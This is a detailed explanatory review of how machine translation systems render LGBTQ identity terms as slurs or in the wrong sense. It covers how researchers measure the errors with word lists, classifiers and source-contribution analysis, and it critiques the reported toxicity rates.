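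The English set has 13 identity terms, including "bisexual", "pansexual", "nonbinary" and "straight". Gamboa and Lee replaced them with six Filipino words. "Bakla" and "bading" refer to people assigned male at birth who have a feminine identity or manner, whom English speakers might describe as gay, queer or nonbinary, or as trans women. "Tomboy" and "lesbiyana" cover both non-heterosexual women and trans men. The other two are the ordinary words for "man" and "woman", which they used for heterosexual people.

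They attribute the difference to how people are classified: many English terms do so by the partners people desire, while local ideas depend more on expression and social role. They left out stereotypes about bisexual, asexual and pansexual people because they considered these concepts foreign to Filipino culture. That may overstate the cultural difference, since Filipino slang has the word "silahis" for a bisexual man.

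Filipinos commonly use all four of the words for queer people to describe themselves. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) add in *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* that most non-heterosexual Filipino men, including those an English speaker would call bisexual, would identify as "bakla" or "bading". "Bakla" is therefore not inherently a slur, though a hostile speaker can use it as one.

One-word translations lose much of what these terms mean. *Bias Attribution in Filipino Language Models* (2025) translates "bakla" as "gay" in a sentence about a promiscuous man. "Gay" works there, but if a trans woman calls herself "bakla", the same translation could misidentify her as a gay man. The Filipino word "tomboy" is misleading because it looks like English, so an English reader may picture a boyish girl when the sentence is about an adult trans man.

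Trinity College Dublin's *lgbtqia glossary* describes "tom" and "dee", words used in Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines for, respectively, masculine and feminine women who are attracted to other women. "Lesbian" covers both but doesn't distinguish between them.

### Words for trans people

Trans people are commonly confused with cross-dressers. ORAM defines a transgender person by identity and a cross-dresser by clothing, and notes that cross-dressing does not indicate a person's gender identity or sexual orientation. A translation that calls a trans woman a cross-dresser is therefore factually wrong, and implies that she is really a man in women's clothes.

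The French and Turkish "travesti" appears in ORAM's entry for "cross-dresser". But in Brazil and Argentina, "travesti" is also a feminine gender identity that many people claim with pride. "Cross-dresser" would be wrong for them, and "trans woman" might be too, since some travestis reject that label.

Guides can differ on which words are respectful. ORAM translates "cross-dresser" with an Arabic phrase for someone who imitates the other sex, while NIJC advises interpreters against a very similar phrase for a man with a woman's appearance. ORAM also gives "al-jins al-thalith" ("the third sex") as an ordinary equivalent of "third gender", but NIJC lists it among colloquial and pejorative expressions.

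Preferred words also change quickly. In 2016 ORAM translated "transgender" as an Arabic phrase about correcting one's gender identity. By 2021 many activists preferred "abir" ("one who crosses") to the older "mutahawwil" ("one who changes"). They also added the first letter of "abir" to the Arabic abbreviation for the LGBTQ community, which had been only the letter "mim".

Keegan Terek, the linguistic anthropologist who wrote the NIJC guide, doubts that the change has reached most Arabic speakers. Some trans people still call themselves "mutahawwil", while others hear it as disparaging. People also use it to insult gay men and lesbians who are not trans. Any fixed list of acceptable words would be wrong for some of these speakers.

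Grammar creates another risk, because Arabic words for people are masculine or feminine. "Abir" and "abira" are both respectful, but a trans woman is "abira", and calling her "abir" treats her as a man.

### The wrong sense of the right word

A translation can also demean people without using an insult. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, Morch and Braun (2026) used Google Translate to translate WinoQueer's 45,540 sentence pairs into German, then corrected the results by hand and with scripts. One of the most common errors was translating "queer" as "seltsam" ("strange"), which happened roughly 8,000 times. WinoQueer has 8,640 pairs about queer people, so the error probably affected most of them.

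The system translated "straight" roughly 10,000 times as "gerade", which describes a line or a direction. German has suitable words for both "straight" and "queer", since speakers commonly say "hetero" and have borrowed "queer". The system chose the wrong sense of the English word in each case.

"Gerade" makes little sense as a description of a person's sexuality, so a German reader would probably suspect a mistake. But when "seltsam" turns "I am a queer parent" into "I am a strange parent", the sentence still makes sense, so the reader has no reason to doubt it, and a check against a word list would flag nothing.

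Morch and Braun changed 29,274 translations, or 64%. They also replaced English names with German ones, so even a perfectly translated sentence about Jessica could need changing, and the 64% is therefore not an error rate.

WinoQueer's sentences are also unusually short and repetitive, so one bad word choice can recur thousands of times. The figures show that a widely used system could make this mistake consistently in 2026, but they don't show how often it happens in ordinary writing.

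Adamidou and Wang tested a much wider vocabulary in *Towards Semi-automatic Construction of Multilingual LGBTQ+ Conceptual Models*, a 2025 conference paper. They used the translation service DeepL on Homosaurus, a catalogue of LGBTQ+ terms for libraries and archives, and compared the output with the preferred Dutch labels for 2,835 entries. They then did the same with QLIT, a related Swedish catalogue.

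| Method | Exact matches, Dutch | Exact matches, Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| DeepL alone | 30.5% | 30.1% |
| With a glossary of 101 words translated by experts | 38.0% | 27.4% |
| With the glossary and correction rules | 58.5% | 58.3% |

Many of the differences that lowered the scores for DeepL alone were matters of house style, so the scores do not mean that 70% of its translations were wrong or offensive. DeepL translated "people" as "mensen" where the experts preferred "personen", and a single missing space could prevent a match. The rules raised the scores partly by making such choices consistent, for instance by replacing "lesbiennes" with "lesbische vrouwen" ("lesbian women").

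Adamidou and Wang also counted how many characters an editor would need to change. With the glossary, just over 70% of the Dutch terms needed at most three edits. This count is useful for estimating an editor's work, but it is a poor measure of how offensive an error is. In Persian script, for example, the neutral "hamjensgara" and the derogatory "hamjensbaz" are also only three edits apart, ignoring spacing.

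### Does a missing word make an insult unavoidable?

One might defend a toxic translation by arguing that the language offered no alternative. The argument has two premises:

1. The target language has no neutral word for the group.
2. A translation must name the group with a single word that the language already has.

If a language has only pejorative words for an identity, and the translator must use an existing word, the translation will be pejorative. ORAM gives the first premise some support by describing the vocabulary for sexual orientation and gender identity in most languages as "limited and pejorative". That is a broad claim, though, and its guide examines only five languages.

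Those five languages have few gaps. The English section lists equivalents in French, Turkish, Persian and Arabic, and marks only two as missing, the Arabic for "heteronormative" and the Persian for "drag king". All five languages have respectful words for "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender". The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *SOGIESC List of Terms Farsi Persian* also gives interpreters Persian equivalents for much rarer terms, such as "aromantic" and "bigender".

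Spanish, Catalan and German all had neutral words available in the best-documented errors, when the systems produced "marica" and "seltsam". An obscure neutral word might still confuse readers, but that is a reason to explain the word rather than replace it with an insult.

When a language has no equivalent term, translators regularly borrow a word or use a phrase. UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, hosts a glossary that suggests "diverse SOGIESC" where people see terms such as "gay" as Western. The abbreviation stands for sexual orientation, gender identity, gender expression and sex characteristics. The phrase works in official documents but would sound odd in personal writing.

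Translators have easily filled gaps in the vocabulary for heterosexual people without using slurs. Adamidou and Wang note that Czech has no counterpart to "straight", so a translator uses the more formal "heterosexuální". Gamboa and Lee found no Filipino word for "straight" either, and used "man" and "woman".

Paraphrases can be less precise than the terms they replace. ORAM points out that "men who have sex with men" describes behaviour, not orientation or identity. Used in place of "gay men", it leaves out a gay man who has never had sex and includes some men who do not consider themselves gay. "Non-normative" is too vague to show whether someone is gay, trans or both. A translator may have to accept some loss of precision, but this is usually less harmful than an insult the speaker never intended.

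The argument is most plausible for a language with few speakers and no published guide, where people might not understand a borrowed word or a short paraphrase. Even then, a translator could use a longer explanation. A translation program that has never seen a neutral word may still produce a slur, but the cause is a gap in its training rather than in the language.

Human interpreters can also have gaps in this vocabulary. *How Do You Say Gay* (2024), a study of refugee interpreters, found that most lacked full knowledge of common English terms for gender and sexual diversity, and that some used derogatory words when translating them. Many of these interpreters had degrees in language or translation. The Canadian refugee board's *SOGIESC List of Terms Spanish* tells decision-makers to correct interpreters who use the wrong terms, but to use "homosexual" if a claimant prefers it.

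## How often identity terms become toxic in translation, and how this is measured

Translation systems can produce an insult even when the target language has a well-known neutral word. The rate varies widely by word and language. In the largest test, from 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues detected offensive words in about 0.4% of all translations and in 1.5% of those about sexual orientation. But when sentences containing "queer" were translated, it became an offensive word in roughly 28% of them in French and 48% in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda.

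The test produced nearly 78 million translations, too many for people to read, so the researchers used software to search them for offensive language. Identity terms cause many of the mistakes such software makes.

### Toxicity word lists

Meta made a toxicity word list for each of the 200 languages in its translation system, NLLB-200. Translators worked from an English list and could add offensive words specific to their own language. The lists cover profanities, common insults, pornographic terms, hate speech, some words used in bullying and some words for body parts associated with sex.

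ETOX, the program that applies the lists, flags a sentence if it contains an entry from the list for its language. The entry must stand between spaces, punctuation marks or the ends of the sentence, so the English entry "ass" does not match "bass" or "assistant". For the same reason, ETOX misses the plural of a slur if the list includes only the singular.

With a word list, anyone can see which word caused a flag. A list is also much easier to make than a toxicity classifier, and in 2022 such classifiers existed for only a few languages.

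But a list that starts from English will mostly contain insults that English speakers thought of. The Egyptian insult "khawwal", for instance, has no exact English equivalent, so it is included only if a translator thinks to add it. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors and translators from too few cultural backgrounds can also distort the lists.

The entries also differ in how reliable they are. *MuTox* (2024), which presents a collection of recordings labelled for toxicity, tests the English and Spanish lists. It measures precision, the share of flagged sentences that are toxic, and recall, the share of toxic sentences that are flagged. Of the 110 English entries that appeared, 59 had a precision above 0.4. "Stupid" and "fool" flagged many sentences that annotators considered harmless, while forms of "fuck" and "shit" had a precision above 0.8. Slurs generally had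 high precision but low recall, because each slur appeared in few of the toxic sentences.

### Toxicity classifiers

The MuTox classifier and its 2026 successor, OmniTOX, assess the whole sentence instead of looking for particular words. An existing encoder turns the sentence into an embedding, and a small network turns the embedding into a single score. The encoder is meant to give sentences with the same meaning similar embeddings, whatever their language.

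Alastruey and colleagues describe the OmniTOX network in full. It reduces an embedding *e* of 1,024 numbers to 512 numbers, then to 128, and finally to one:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*W*₁*e* + *b*₁)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*W*₂*h*₁ + *b*₂)

*z* = *W*₃*h*₂ + *b*₃

Each *W* is a table of weights, each *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, *z*, is a logit, which can be any real number. The formula σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts it into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of −4 gives about 0.02.

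The encoder stays fixed, so training adjusts only the roughly 590,000 weights and constants in the small network. Alastruey and colleagues trained it in about five minutes on 60,194 labelled examples in 30 languages, with about 40% of the examples in English or Spanish.

Alastruey and colleagues measured OmniTOX's accuracy as the chance that it scores a random toxic sentence higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. OmniTOX averaged 0.86 across the 30 languages, compared with 0.80 for MuTox, but its scores in individual languages ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. It accepts text in 1,600 languages, and nobody has tested it in most of them. Alastruey and colleagues also warn that the encoder was not explicitly trained to preserve differences in toxicity. If it gives "lesbian" and "dyke" nearly the same embedding, the small network will have little basis for telling them apart.

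### When detectors flag harmless words

A word list cannot distinguish a reclaimed word from an insult. If "dyke" is on the list, ETOX flags "I'm a dyke" even when a lesbian says it with pride. A classifier could in principle use the rest of the sentence, but it would need more than one rule for reclaimed words. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how communities see reclaimed slurs, found that interpretations depend on the slur, the context and the writer's identity.

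Classifiers also flag words that are not slurs. They learn from labelled examples, many of them from the internet, where people often mention gay people to abuse them. If most of the training sentences containing "gay" are abusive, a classifier can reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 papers about language technology and queer people, several of which showed classifiers marking "gay", "trans" or "queer" as toxic in neutral or even positive sentences.

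The detectors in the translation studies share this problem to some extent. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,954 English and Spanish recordings for toxicity and for mentions of social groups. They measured the false positive rate, the share of harmless recordings that a detector flagged as toxic. ETOX's rate was high and rose further when a recording mentioned a group. MuTox's rate also rose when it had only a transcript, and was higher for recordings that mentioned women than for those that mentioned no group.

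MuTox flagged fewer harmless mentions of groups when it had access to the sound than when it had only the transcript. The transcript result is more relevant here because most translation tests use written text. Detoxify, a text-only classifier, had a low false positive rate, which was even lower for recordings that mentioned groups, so text classifiers don't necessarily have a bias toward flagging these mentions.

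Toxicity classifiers make more errors on queer slang. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 English sentences from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit, covering more than 500 slang terms. They kept only sentences that annotators had judged harmless, so any toxic label is a false positive. A classifier from the Dolma project labelled 7.81% of the sentences toxic (about 266), and a version of HateBERT labelled 31.16% toxic (about 1,061).

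Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some terms that were never slurs scored just as high. These terms included "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", which come from drag culture and have long been associated with Black and Latino communities in the United States. Veloso and colleagues suspect that the classifiers also misread "cunty", a compliment for confident femininity, because it contains a vulgar word.

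These two rates do not apply directly to translation tests, which use other detectors and mostly plainer words. The large gap between them is still a warning that two detectors can give very different results for the same text.

### The 2022 test

Costa-jussà and colleagues took their 472,991 English sentences from HolisticBias, a set that combines 26 templates, nearly 600 descriptors and 30 nouns. For example, the template "I am a [noun phrase]", the descriptor "disabled" and the noun "parent" produce "I am a disabled parent". The descriptors cover 13 topics, such as age, religion and sexual orientation, and one topic consists of nonsense words like "blicket".

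The researchers translated every sentence with the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, but left out 36 of its languages. For 27 of these, including Hindi, Bengali and Thai, they could not reliably split the text into words. Seven others, including Japanese and Korean, had technical problems, and the word lists for the remaining two were too inaccurate. The results therefore do not cover several of the world's most widely spoken languages.

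ETOX flagged none of the English sentences, so the researchers counted every flagged translation as added toxicity.

| Topic of the descriptor | Translations flagged |
|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 3.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 1.5% |
| Gender and sex | 0.7% |
| Ability | 0.4% |
| All topics together | 0.36% |

Nonsense words probably rank first because the system has to guess what they mean. It often translated "doff" as an offensive word, perhaps because "dof" is South African slang for "stupid". Unfamiliarity itself therefore seems to raise the risk of a toxic translation, which might explain some of the errors with rarer terms such as "demisexual". It does not explain well why "gay" and "lesbian", which are common English words, were among the descriptors that most often became toxic.

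The overall rate was below 1% in all but 13 of the 164 languages and above 2% in six: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. The reported maximum of 5% partly reflects the method, because the researchers removed any language with a higher rate on the grounds that its word list must be faulty. Those lists may have been faulty, but the rule would also remove a language in which the system really did produce toxic words that often.

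The researchers traced each offensive word back to the part of the English sentence it most likely translated. It came from the descriptor in 75.6% of the flagged sentences, from the template in 17.4% and from the noun in 7.0%. But in three of the six languages with the highest totals, most offensive words came from parts of the sentence other than the identity term. In Yoruba and Luo, most came from the template, and these nearly always translated "worst" in "I think [plural noun phrase] are the worst". In Southwestern Dinka, more than half came from nouns such as "grandparent".

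The rate of toxic translations also varied by template. It was highest for "I hate [plural noun phrase]" and the template with "worst", but close behind was the compliment "I think [plural noun phrase] are the best", where an insult is plainly wrong. Templates that expressed love or hate generally had higher rates than the others.

A smaller, 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 had almost the same overall rate, 0.38%. "Lesbian", "gay" and "queer" were again among the descriptors that most often became toxic. The similarity is only weak confirmation, because Meta had trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one.

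### "Queer" in four languages

HolisticBias averages about 780 sentences per descriptor, so dividing the reported counts for "queer" by 780 gives approximate error rates for the word in four languages.

| Language | Toxic translations of "queer" | Approximate share of its sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 374 | 48% |
| French | 218 | 28% |
| Basque | 201 | 26% |
| Catalan | 24 | 3% |

These shares are far higher than the averages for whole languages. A linguist confirmed toxicity in only 897 of the 472,991 French sentences, or 0.19%, so the rate for "queer" was nearly 150 times the average. If the 218 cases are all among those 897, this descriptor accounts for about a quarter of the confirmed French cases. The low French average can therefore make the problem seem negligible even though French readers of texts about queer people would encounter it often.

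The shares count only offensive words that were on the lists, so the other 72% of the French translations may still be poor. For example, the system may have chosen a word for "strange", as Google Translate often did in the German test by Morch and Braun.

These figures also don't measure how often real users encounter the error. The 780 sentences differ only in their templates and nouns, so the 374 Kinyarwanda cases are closer to one mistake repeated in many settings than to 374 separate mistakes. The sentences imitate casual American conversation, and Costa-jussà and colleagues caution that they cannot represent other uses, such as biographies.

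### Checking the flags by hand

Native speakers of seven target languages then judged whether the listed word in each flagged translation was toxic in its sentence. The share of wrong flags varied widely.

| Language | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were wrong | Confirmed, as a share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% | 0.39% |
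| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% | 1.01% |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% | 1.05% |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% | 0.16% |
| Simplified Chinese | 49 | 29 | 59.2% | 0.004% |

The fourth column, which Costa-jussà and colleagues call a false positive rate, gives the share of flagged sentences that were harmless. Bell and colleagues instead measured the share of harmless sentences that a detector flagged. Only 29 of nearly half a million Chinese sentences were wrongly flagged, a tiny share of the harmless ones, but those 29 made up most of the Chinese flags.

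Wrong flags usually occur because the listed word also has an innocent sense. The instructions to the linguists give the example of "prick", which is harmless in "You should feel nothing but a small prick".

The flags are therefore reliable for Spanish, Catalan and French, but the Persian total needs reducing by about a third. Nobody checked the flags for the other languages with flagged translations, including all six with rates above 2%. Only one linguist checked each file, so there is no measure of how far two linguists would have agreed.

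The linguists judged whether a translated word was toxic, but not whether the English was already offensive. HolisticBias deliberately includes some descriptors that many people reject, such as "trailer trash", an American insult for poor people. That term was not on the English word list, so a faithful, equally insulting translation would count as added toxicity. The same problem arises with "hermaphrodite", but not with "gay" or "lesbian". It arises with "queer" only if the word is read as an insult, which makes little sense in "I love being a queer parent".

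### What the second check could not find

The researchers also looked for toxicity that ETOX had missed. For each language, they selected up to 300 unflagged translations from the topics, templates and nouns with the most toxicity. The annotators found no missed words in Spanish, Catalan, Western Persian, Kinyarwanda or Simplified Chinese. They found two in Traditional Chinese (0.7%), seven in Basque (2.5%) and eight in French (2.9%).

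These numbers are low partly because annotators could report a word only if it was another form of a listed word, such as a missing plural. The instructions told them to ignore any other word, even if they personally considered it toxic. The researchers said judging such opinions was far beyond the scope of their analysis.

If a list contains one slur for lesbians but lacks another, and the system uses the second, ETOX does not flag the translation. An annotator who recognises the insult has to leave it unmarked, so it is not counted as a false negative. Zero false negatives in Spanish therefore means that the list covered the forms of its own entries well, but it is no evidence that the list contained every Spanish slur.

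Even by the narrow check, ETOX may have missed many toxic translations. The French sample came from the riskiest sentences, so its 2.9% rate should not be applied to the whole set. But if the true rate across all the French sentences were only a tenth of that, ETOX would have missed nearly 1,400 toxic translations, more than the 898 sentences it flagged.

The researchers found far less toxicity when they ran the same check on translations of FLORES-200, a standard test set of formal sentences. Across the same languages, ETOX flagged 37 translations, and the linguists confirmed only five as toxic, four of them in Kinyarwanda. A lower count was expected because FLORES-200 is much smaller than HolisticBias, but the comparison still shows why a general test can miss how a system translates identity terms such as "queer".

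### Later versions of HolisticBias

The original set had no human translations to compare with the machine translations. For *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023) had professional linguists translate 325 of the original sentences into 50 languages, with masculine and feminine versions where a language marks gender. The linguists had to consult dictionaries or other credible sources instead of relying on personal experience, and two reviewers from other companies checked the translations.

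The researchers chose 118 descriptors, including the 44 that most often became toxic in the 2022 test. They used the new translations to study gender and general translation quality, so they did not report a new toxicity rate.

The next extension, *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024), presents about 6 million sentences in eight languages, including French, Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. Linguists translated the templates and descriptors separately, and a program combined them with nouns from an existing list, choosing forms that agreed in gender and number.

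Tan and colleagues ran NLLB-200 in both directions between English and the other languages. Having human translations allowed them to use stricter rules:

- With ETOX, they counted a translation only if it contained more offensive words than both the source and the human translation.
- With MuTox, they counted it only if its score was above 0.9 while the human translation stayed below 0.5.

Added toxicity reached 1.7% by the first rule and 2.3% by the second. These are the highest rates for any language and direction, not averages, so they cannot be compared with the 0.36% from 2022. Comparing the output with a human translation avoids counting cases like "trailer trash", where a faithful translation has to be offensive. But if the human translator used a slur for a neutral word, the machine could use one too without it being counted.

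Sexual orientation no longer caused the most toxicity. Descriptors about ability did in translations from English, and those about body type did in translations into English. The change is more likely due to the choice of words than to progress. Tan and colleagues write that they excluded the descriptors already in the 2023 set, which included "queer", "gay" and "transsexual" as well as the worst 44 from 2022. They seem to have missed some, because one of their printed examples is a question about "queer boys". But if they removed most of these words, they also removed much of what had put sexual orientation near the top.

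### The 2026 Omnilingual MT test

In March 2026 Alastruey and colleagues tested four systems for added toxicity in 207 languages, using OmniTOX instead of a word list. Two were their own, and the others were NLLB-200 and Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter general language model from Google.

OmniTOX gives systematically higher scores in some languages than in others, so they corrected for this first. For each language they took the average logit, μ, over a set of harmless sentences. They subtracted μ from the logit of each source sentence and each translation, and then compared the two:

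Δ = (*z*_translation − μ_translation) − (*z*_source − μ_source)

They flagged a translation if Δ was above a threshold τ and its uncorrected score was above 0.20. The second condition removed translations whose score had risen but was still very low.

As an example with invented figures, suppose that "My sister is a lesbian" is translated into French with a slur, that μ is −4.0 for English and −3.0 for French, and that τ is 2.2. If OmniTOX scores "lesbian" as harmless, it might give the English sentence a logit of −4.5 and the French one 0.5. The corrected values are −0.5 and 3.5, so Δ is 4.0. The French score is 0.62, and the translation is flagged.

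Now suppose OmniTOX is biased against the word "lesbian" and gives the English sentence a logit of −2.0. Its corrected value becomes 2.0 and Δ falls to 1.5. The slur goes unflagged because the bias has reduced the difference used to detect it.

The same subtraction helps when the translation is good. If OmniTOX is equally biased against the neutral "lesbienne" and gives it a logit of −1.0, the corrected value is again 2.0 and Δ is zero. The formula therefore avoids flagging neutral translations, but it can miss slurs when the source contains a word the classifier is biased against.

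| System | Flagged, into English | Flagged, from English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB | 0.69% | 0.04% |
| OMT-LLaMA | 0.52% | 0.06% |

Alastruey and colleagues concluded that none of the systems added toxicity to a meaningful degree. This is encouraging for ordinary text but weak evidence about identity terms, because all the sentences came from BOUQuET, a collection that professionals wrote to be non-toxic. The researchers say BOUQuET may trigger little added toxicity, and they suggest using the set by Tan and colleagues in future.

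The way the threshold was set is another reason for caution. Alastruey and colleagues also used BOUQuET to calculate the language averages and to set τ at the 95th percentile of Δ. By design, then, about 5% of the pairs used to set τ exceed it, before the second condition removes some of them. The paper's wording suggests that these were human translations. If so, the low rates mean that the machine translations mostly scored like human ones on the same harmless sentences. If they were machine translations, a system that added toxicity everywhere would have raised the threshold used to judge it.

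They don't report having people check the flagged sentences. With so few flags, a small number of OmniTOX errors could change how the systems rank.

### Tests of general language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often general language models turn neutral identity terms into insults. The test of Gemma 3 comes closest, but its sentences were not chosen for their identity terms. The review by Weber and colleagues includes papers from a major 2025 conference, but its section on machine translation is about pronouns and gender-fair language. Morch and Braun's work is recent, but they corrected translations for another purpose and did not count insults.

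Two earlier studies show related errors. *Beyond Binary Gender* (2024) put different identity terms into the same English sentences and compared the Chinese translations. In one sentence, someone gives a "gruff" response. The translation described a hoarse voice when the speaker was a man, but used a word closer in meaning to "brutal" when the sentence contained a non-binary identity term. The study found that translations tended to be more negative in such cases. Checking only the translation of the identity term would miss this kind of harm.

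*Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024) examined how a GPT model's translations into English affected hate speech detection. The model mistranslated "基佬" ("jilao"), a brash Chinese slang word for gay men, and a detector then labelled a harmless post as hateful. In another post, the model dropped "男同" ("nantong"), an abbreviation for gay men, and the detector missed the hatred. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

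The 2022 figures therefore remain the most detailed evidence, although they describe a system that is several years old. Researchers could repeat the test on current models using the 2023 set, which has human translations of sentences with "queer", "gay" and "transsexual" in 50 languages. These translations would provide acceptable words to compare with a model's choices. Researchers would have to add "lesbian", which is missing from the set's list of descriptors.

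## Why the system picks the offensive word

The 2022 test shows which identity terms became insults, but not why. A slur may appear because the system mistranslated a word such as "queer", or because it produced a word unrelated to anything in the source. Researchers have tried to distinguish these faults by measuring how much each output word depends on the source sentence.

### Mistranslation and hallucination

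A mistranslated toxic word corresponds to a word in the source, while a hallucinated one does not. In an example of mistranslation from Costa-jussà and colleagues, "gangly" becomes the Catalan "malparit". In their French example of hallucination, "grosse" already translates "chubby", so no English word corresponds to "chatte".

Deciding whether two words correspond takes judgement. For *HalOmi*, a collection of translations labelled for hallucinations, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) asked annotators whether the two words belong to the same broad category of meaning, whether they have a semantic connection, and whether the annotator can think of a reasonable theory that links them. A word counts as a hallucination only if all three answers are "no". The third question is generous, since an annotator could link "malparit", which literally means something like "badly born", to "gangly" through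 the idea of a badly formed body.

By this standard, translating "gay" or "queer" as a slur for gay men is a mistranslation rather than a hallucination, because the slur refers to much the same people as the original word. A hallucinated word would refer to the right group only by coincidence.

The words already produced could still contribute some of the hostility, since an insult may be more likely after a translation of "I hate" than after one of "I love being". But the compliment "I think [plural noun phrase] are the best" was also among the three templates that most often led to toxic translations. In a language with English word order, the decoder has translated only "I think" when it reaches the identity term, so hostile earlier output cannot explain those errors.

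### How ALTI+ estimates source contribution

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, the method used in the 2022 test. ALTI+ estimates source contribution, which is how much an output word depends on the source sentence rather than on the words already produced.

1. A translation model works in layers. At each position, a layer builds a new list of numbers by adding together adjusted versions of the lists it receives. ALTI+ splits this total back into its parts.
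2. It measures the distance between each part and the total by adding up the differences, number by number. A part close to the total has contributed a lot.
3. It converts the distances into shares that add up to 1.
4. It traces the shares through all the layers, multiplying them along each path from an input word to the output and then adding the paths together.
5. It adds up the shares of all the source words. The result is the source contribution, and the remainder belongs to the words already produced.

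For the third step, let *s* be the sum of the numbers in the total, ignoring minus signs, and let *d*ⱼ be the distance of part *j* from the total. The share of part *j* is:

*c*ⱼ = max(0, *s* − *d*ⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, *s* − *d*ₖ)

Suppose a layer produces (4, 2) by adding (3, 1) from the source and (1, 1) from the earlier output. Here *s* is 6. The source part differs from the total by 1 + 1 = 2, and the earlier-output part differs by 3 + 1 = 4. Subtracting these distances from 6 leaves 4 and 2, so the source's share is 67% and the earlier output's is 33%.

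ALTI+ also matches each output word to the source word that contributed most to it. The researchers used these matches to trace most toxic words back to descriptors. But some source word always contributes most, even when the output is a hallucination, so a match does not prove that the two words correspond.

*No Language Left Behind* applies ALTI+ to four translations into English.

| Output word | Source language | Source contribution | What happened |
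|---|---|---|---|
| "idiots" | Wolof | 0.35 | Hallucination in a sentence about biological clocks |
| "ass", in "a pain in the ass" | Quechua | 0.20 | Hallucination in a sentence about treating symptoms |
| "penis" | Northern Kurdish | 0.68 | Mistranslation of a word for "claw" |
| "Nazis" | German | 0.77 | Correct translation |

In the Quechua case, most of the contribution came from the words "pain in the", which make "ass" a likely next word in English whatever the source is about. The four examples separate clearly, but the team chose them as illustrations, so other cases may be less clear.

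ALTI+ can show how much the model relied on the source when it chose a word, but it can't explain why the model would choose a slur over "lesbienne". The method stops at the decoder's last list of numbers, before the model turns that list into a probability for each piece in its vocabulary, so both candidates have the same source contribution at a given point in the translation.

### Is half the toxicity hallucinated?

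Costa-jussà and colleagues compared toxic and non-toxic output words that ALTI+ had matched to descriptors.

| | Toxic words | Non-toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| Average source contribution | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Share of words with a contribution above 40% | 45.6% | 54.8% |

"Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale" treats a word as much more likely to be a hallucination if its source contribution is below 40%. Because 45.6% of the toxic words are above that line, the paper concludes that mistranslation causes a good proportion of the toxicity and that the rest may be connected with hallucination. A low source contribution doesn't prove that a word was hallucinated, so these figures don't show that the system hallucinates about half of its toxic words.

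That reading is implausible because about 45% of the non-toxic words also fall below the line, and it is hard to believe that so many harmless translations of descriptors correspond to nothing in the source. The average contribution for all output words was 39.0%, so even an average word would fall below it.

The cut-off also depended on the result, because the researchers placed it at the edge of a region where toxicity was especially high. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) used ALTI+ much more strictly. They set their cut-off at the lowest 0.02% of scores for well-supported languages, then discarded any candidates that other measures rated as good translations.

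A rough calculation gives a better idea of how much hallucination the gap could represent. Suppose that every hallucinated word falls below 40%, and that the other toxic words fall below it as often as non-toxic words do. If *h* is the hallucinated share of the toxic words, then:

*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.452 = 0.544

This makes *h* about 0.17, or one toxic word in six. Nobody has tested the two assumptions, so the true share could be higher or lower, but the data fit one sixth at least as well as one half.

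The significance tests do not justify the larger estimate. The median source contribution differed significantly between toxic and non-toxic translations of descriptors in 84% of the languages with toxic translations, but with so many sentences, even a tiny difference can be significant. The sentences are also far from independent, since hundreds of them repeat the same descriptor. A second test checked whether source contribution fell below 40% more often in toxic translations than in the others, and found a significant difference in only 59% of the languages. The researchers conclude that low source contribution "may play some small role".

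Even if the difference is real, it might have another cause. Ferrando and colleagues found much lower source contributions when translating from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish, so a language with little training text could have both low source contributions and more toxicity. That doesn't seem to explain the gap here, because giving every language equal weight barely changes it (45.7% against 54.3%).

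The choice of descriptors is harder to rule out as an explanation, because toxic translations come disproportionately from a few words, such as "lesbian" and "queer". These words may have unusual source contributions even when the system translates them well. Comparing toxic and harmless translations of the same descriptor would remove this problem.

### Does low source contribution indicate hallucination?

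The evidence for this link is mixed. Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations by inserting a meaningless token into the unfinished translation, and found that source contribution dropped. But because they altered the output itself, the result may not apply to hallucinations that arise on their own.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, instead altered English source sentences by misspelling words, adding capital letters or inserting a random token. They collected 2,200 cases in which the change turned a reasonable Chinese translation into a hallucination. Using a related method, they found that the source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the original translations. But in the hallucinations, unlike in the originals, the model relied on the same few source words,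 mostly near the beginning, throughout the sentence.

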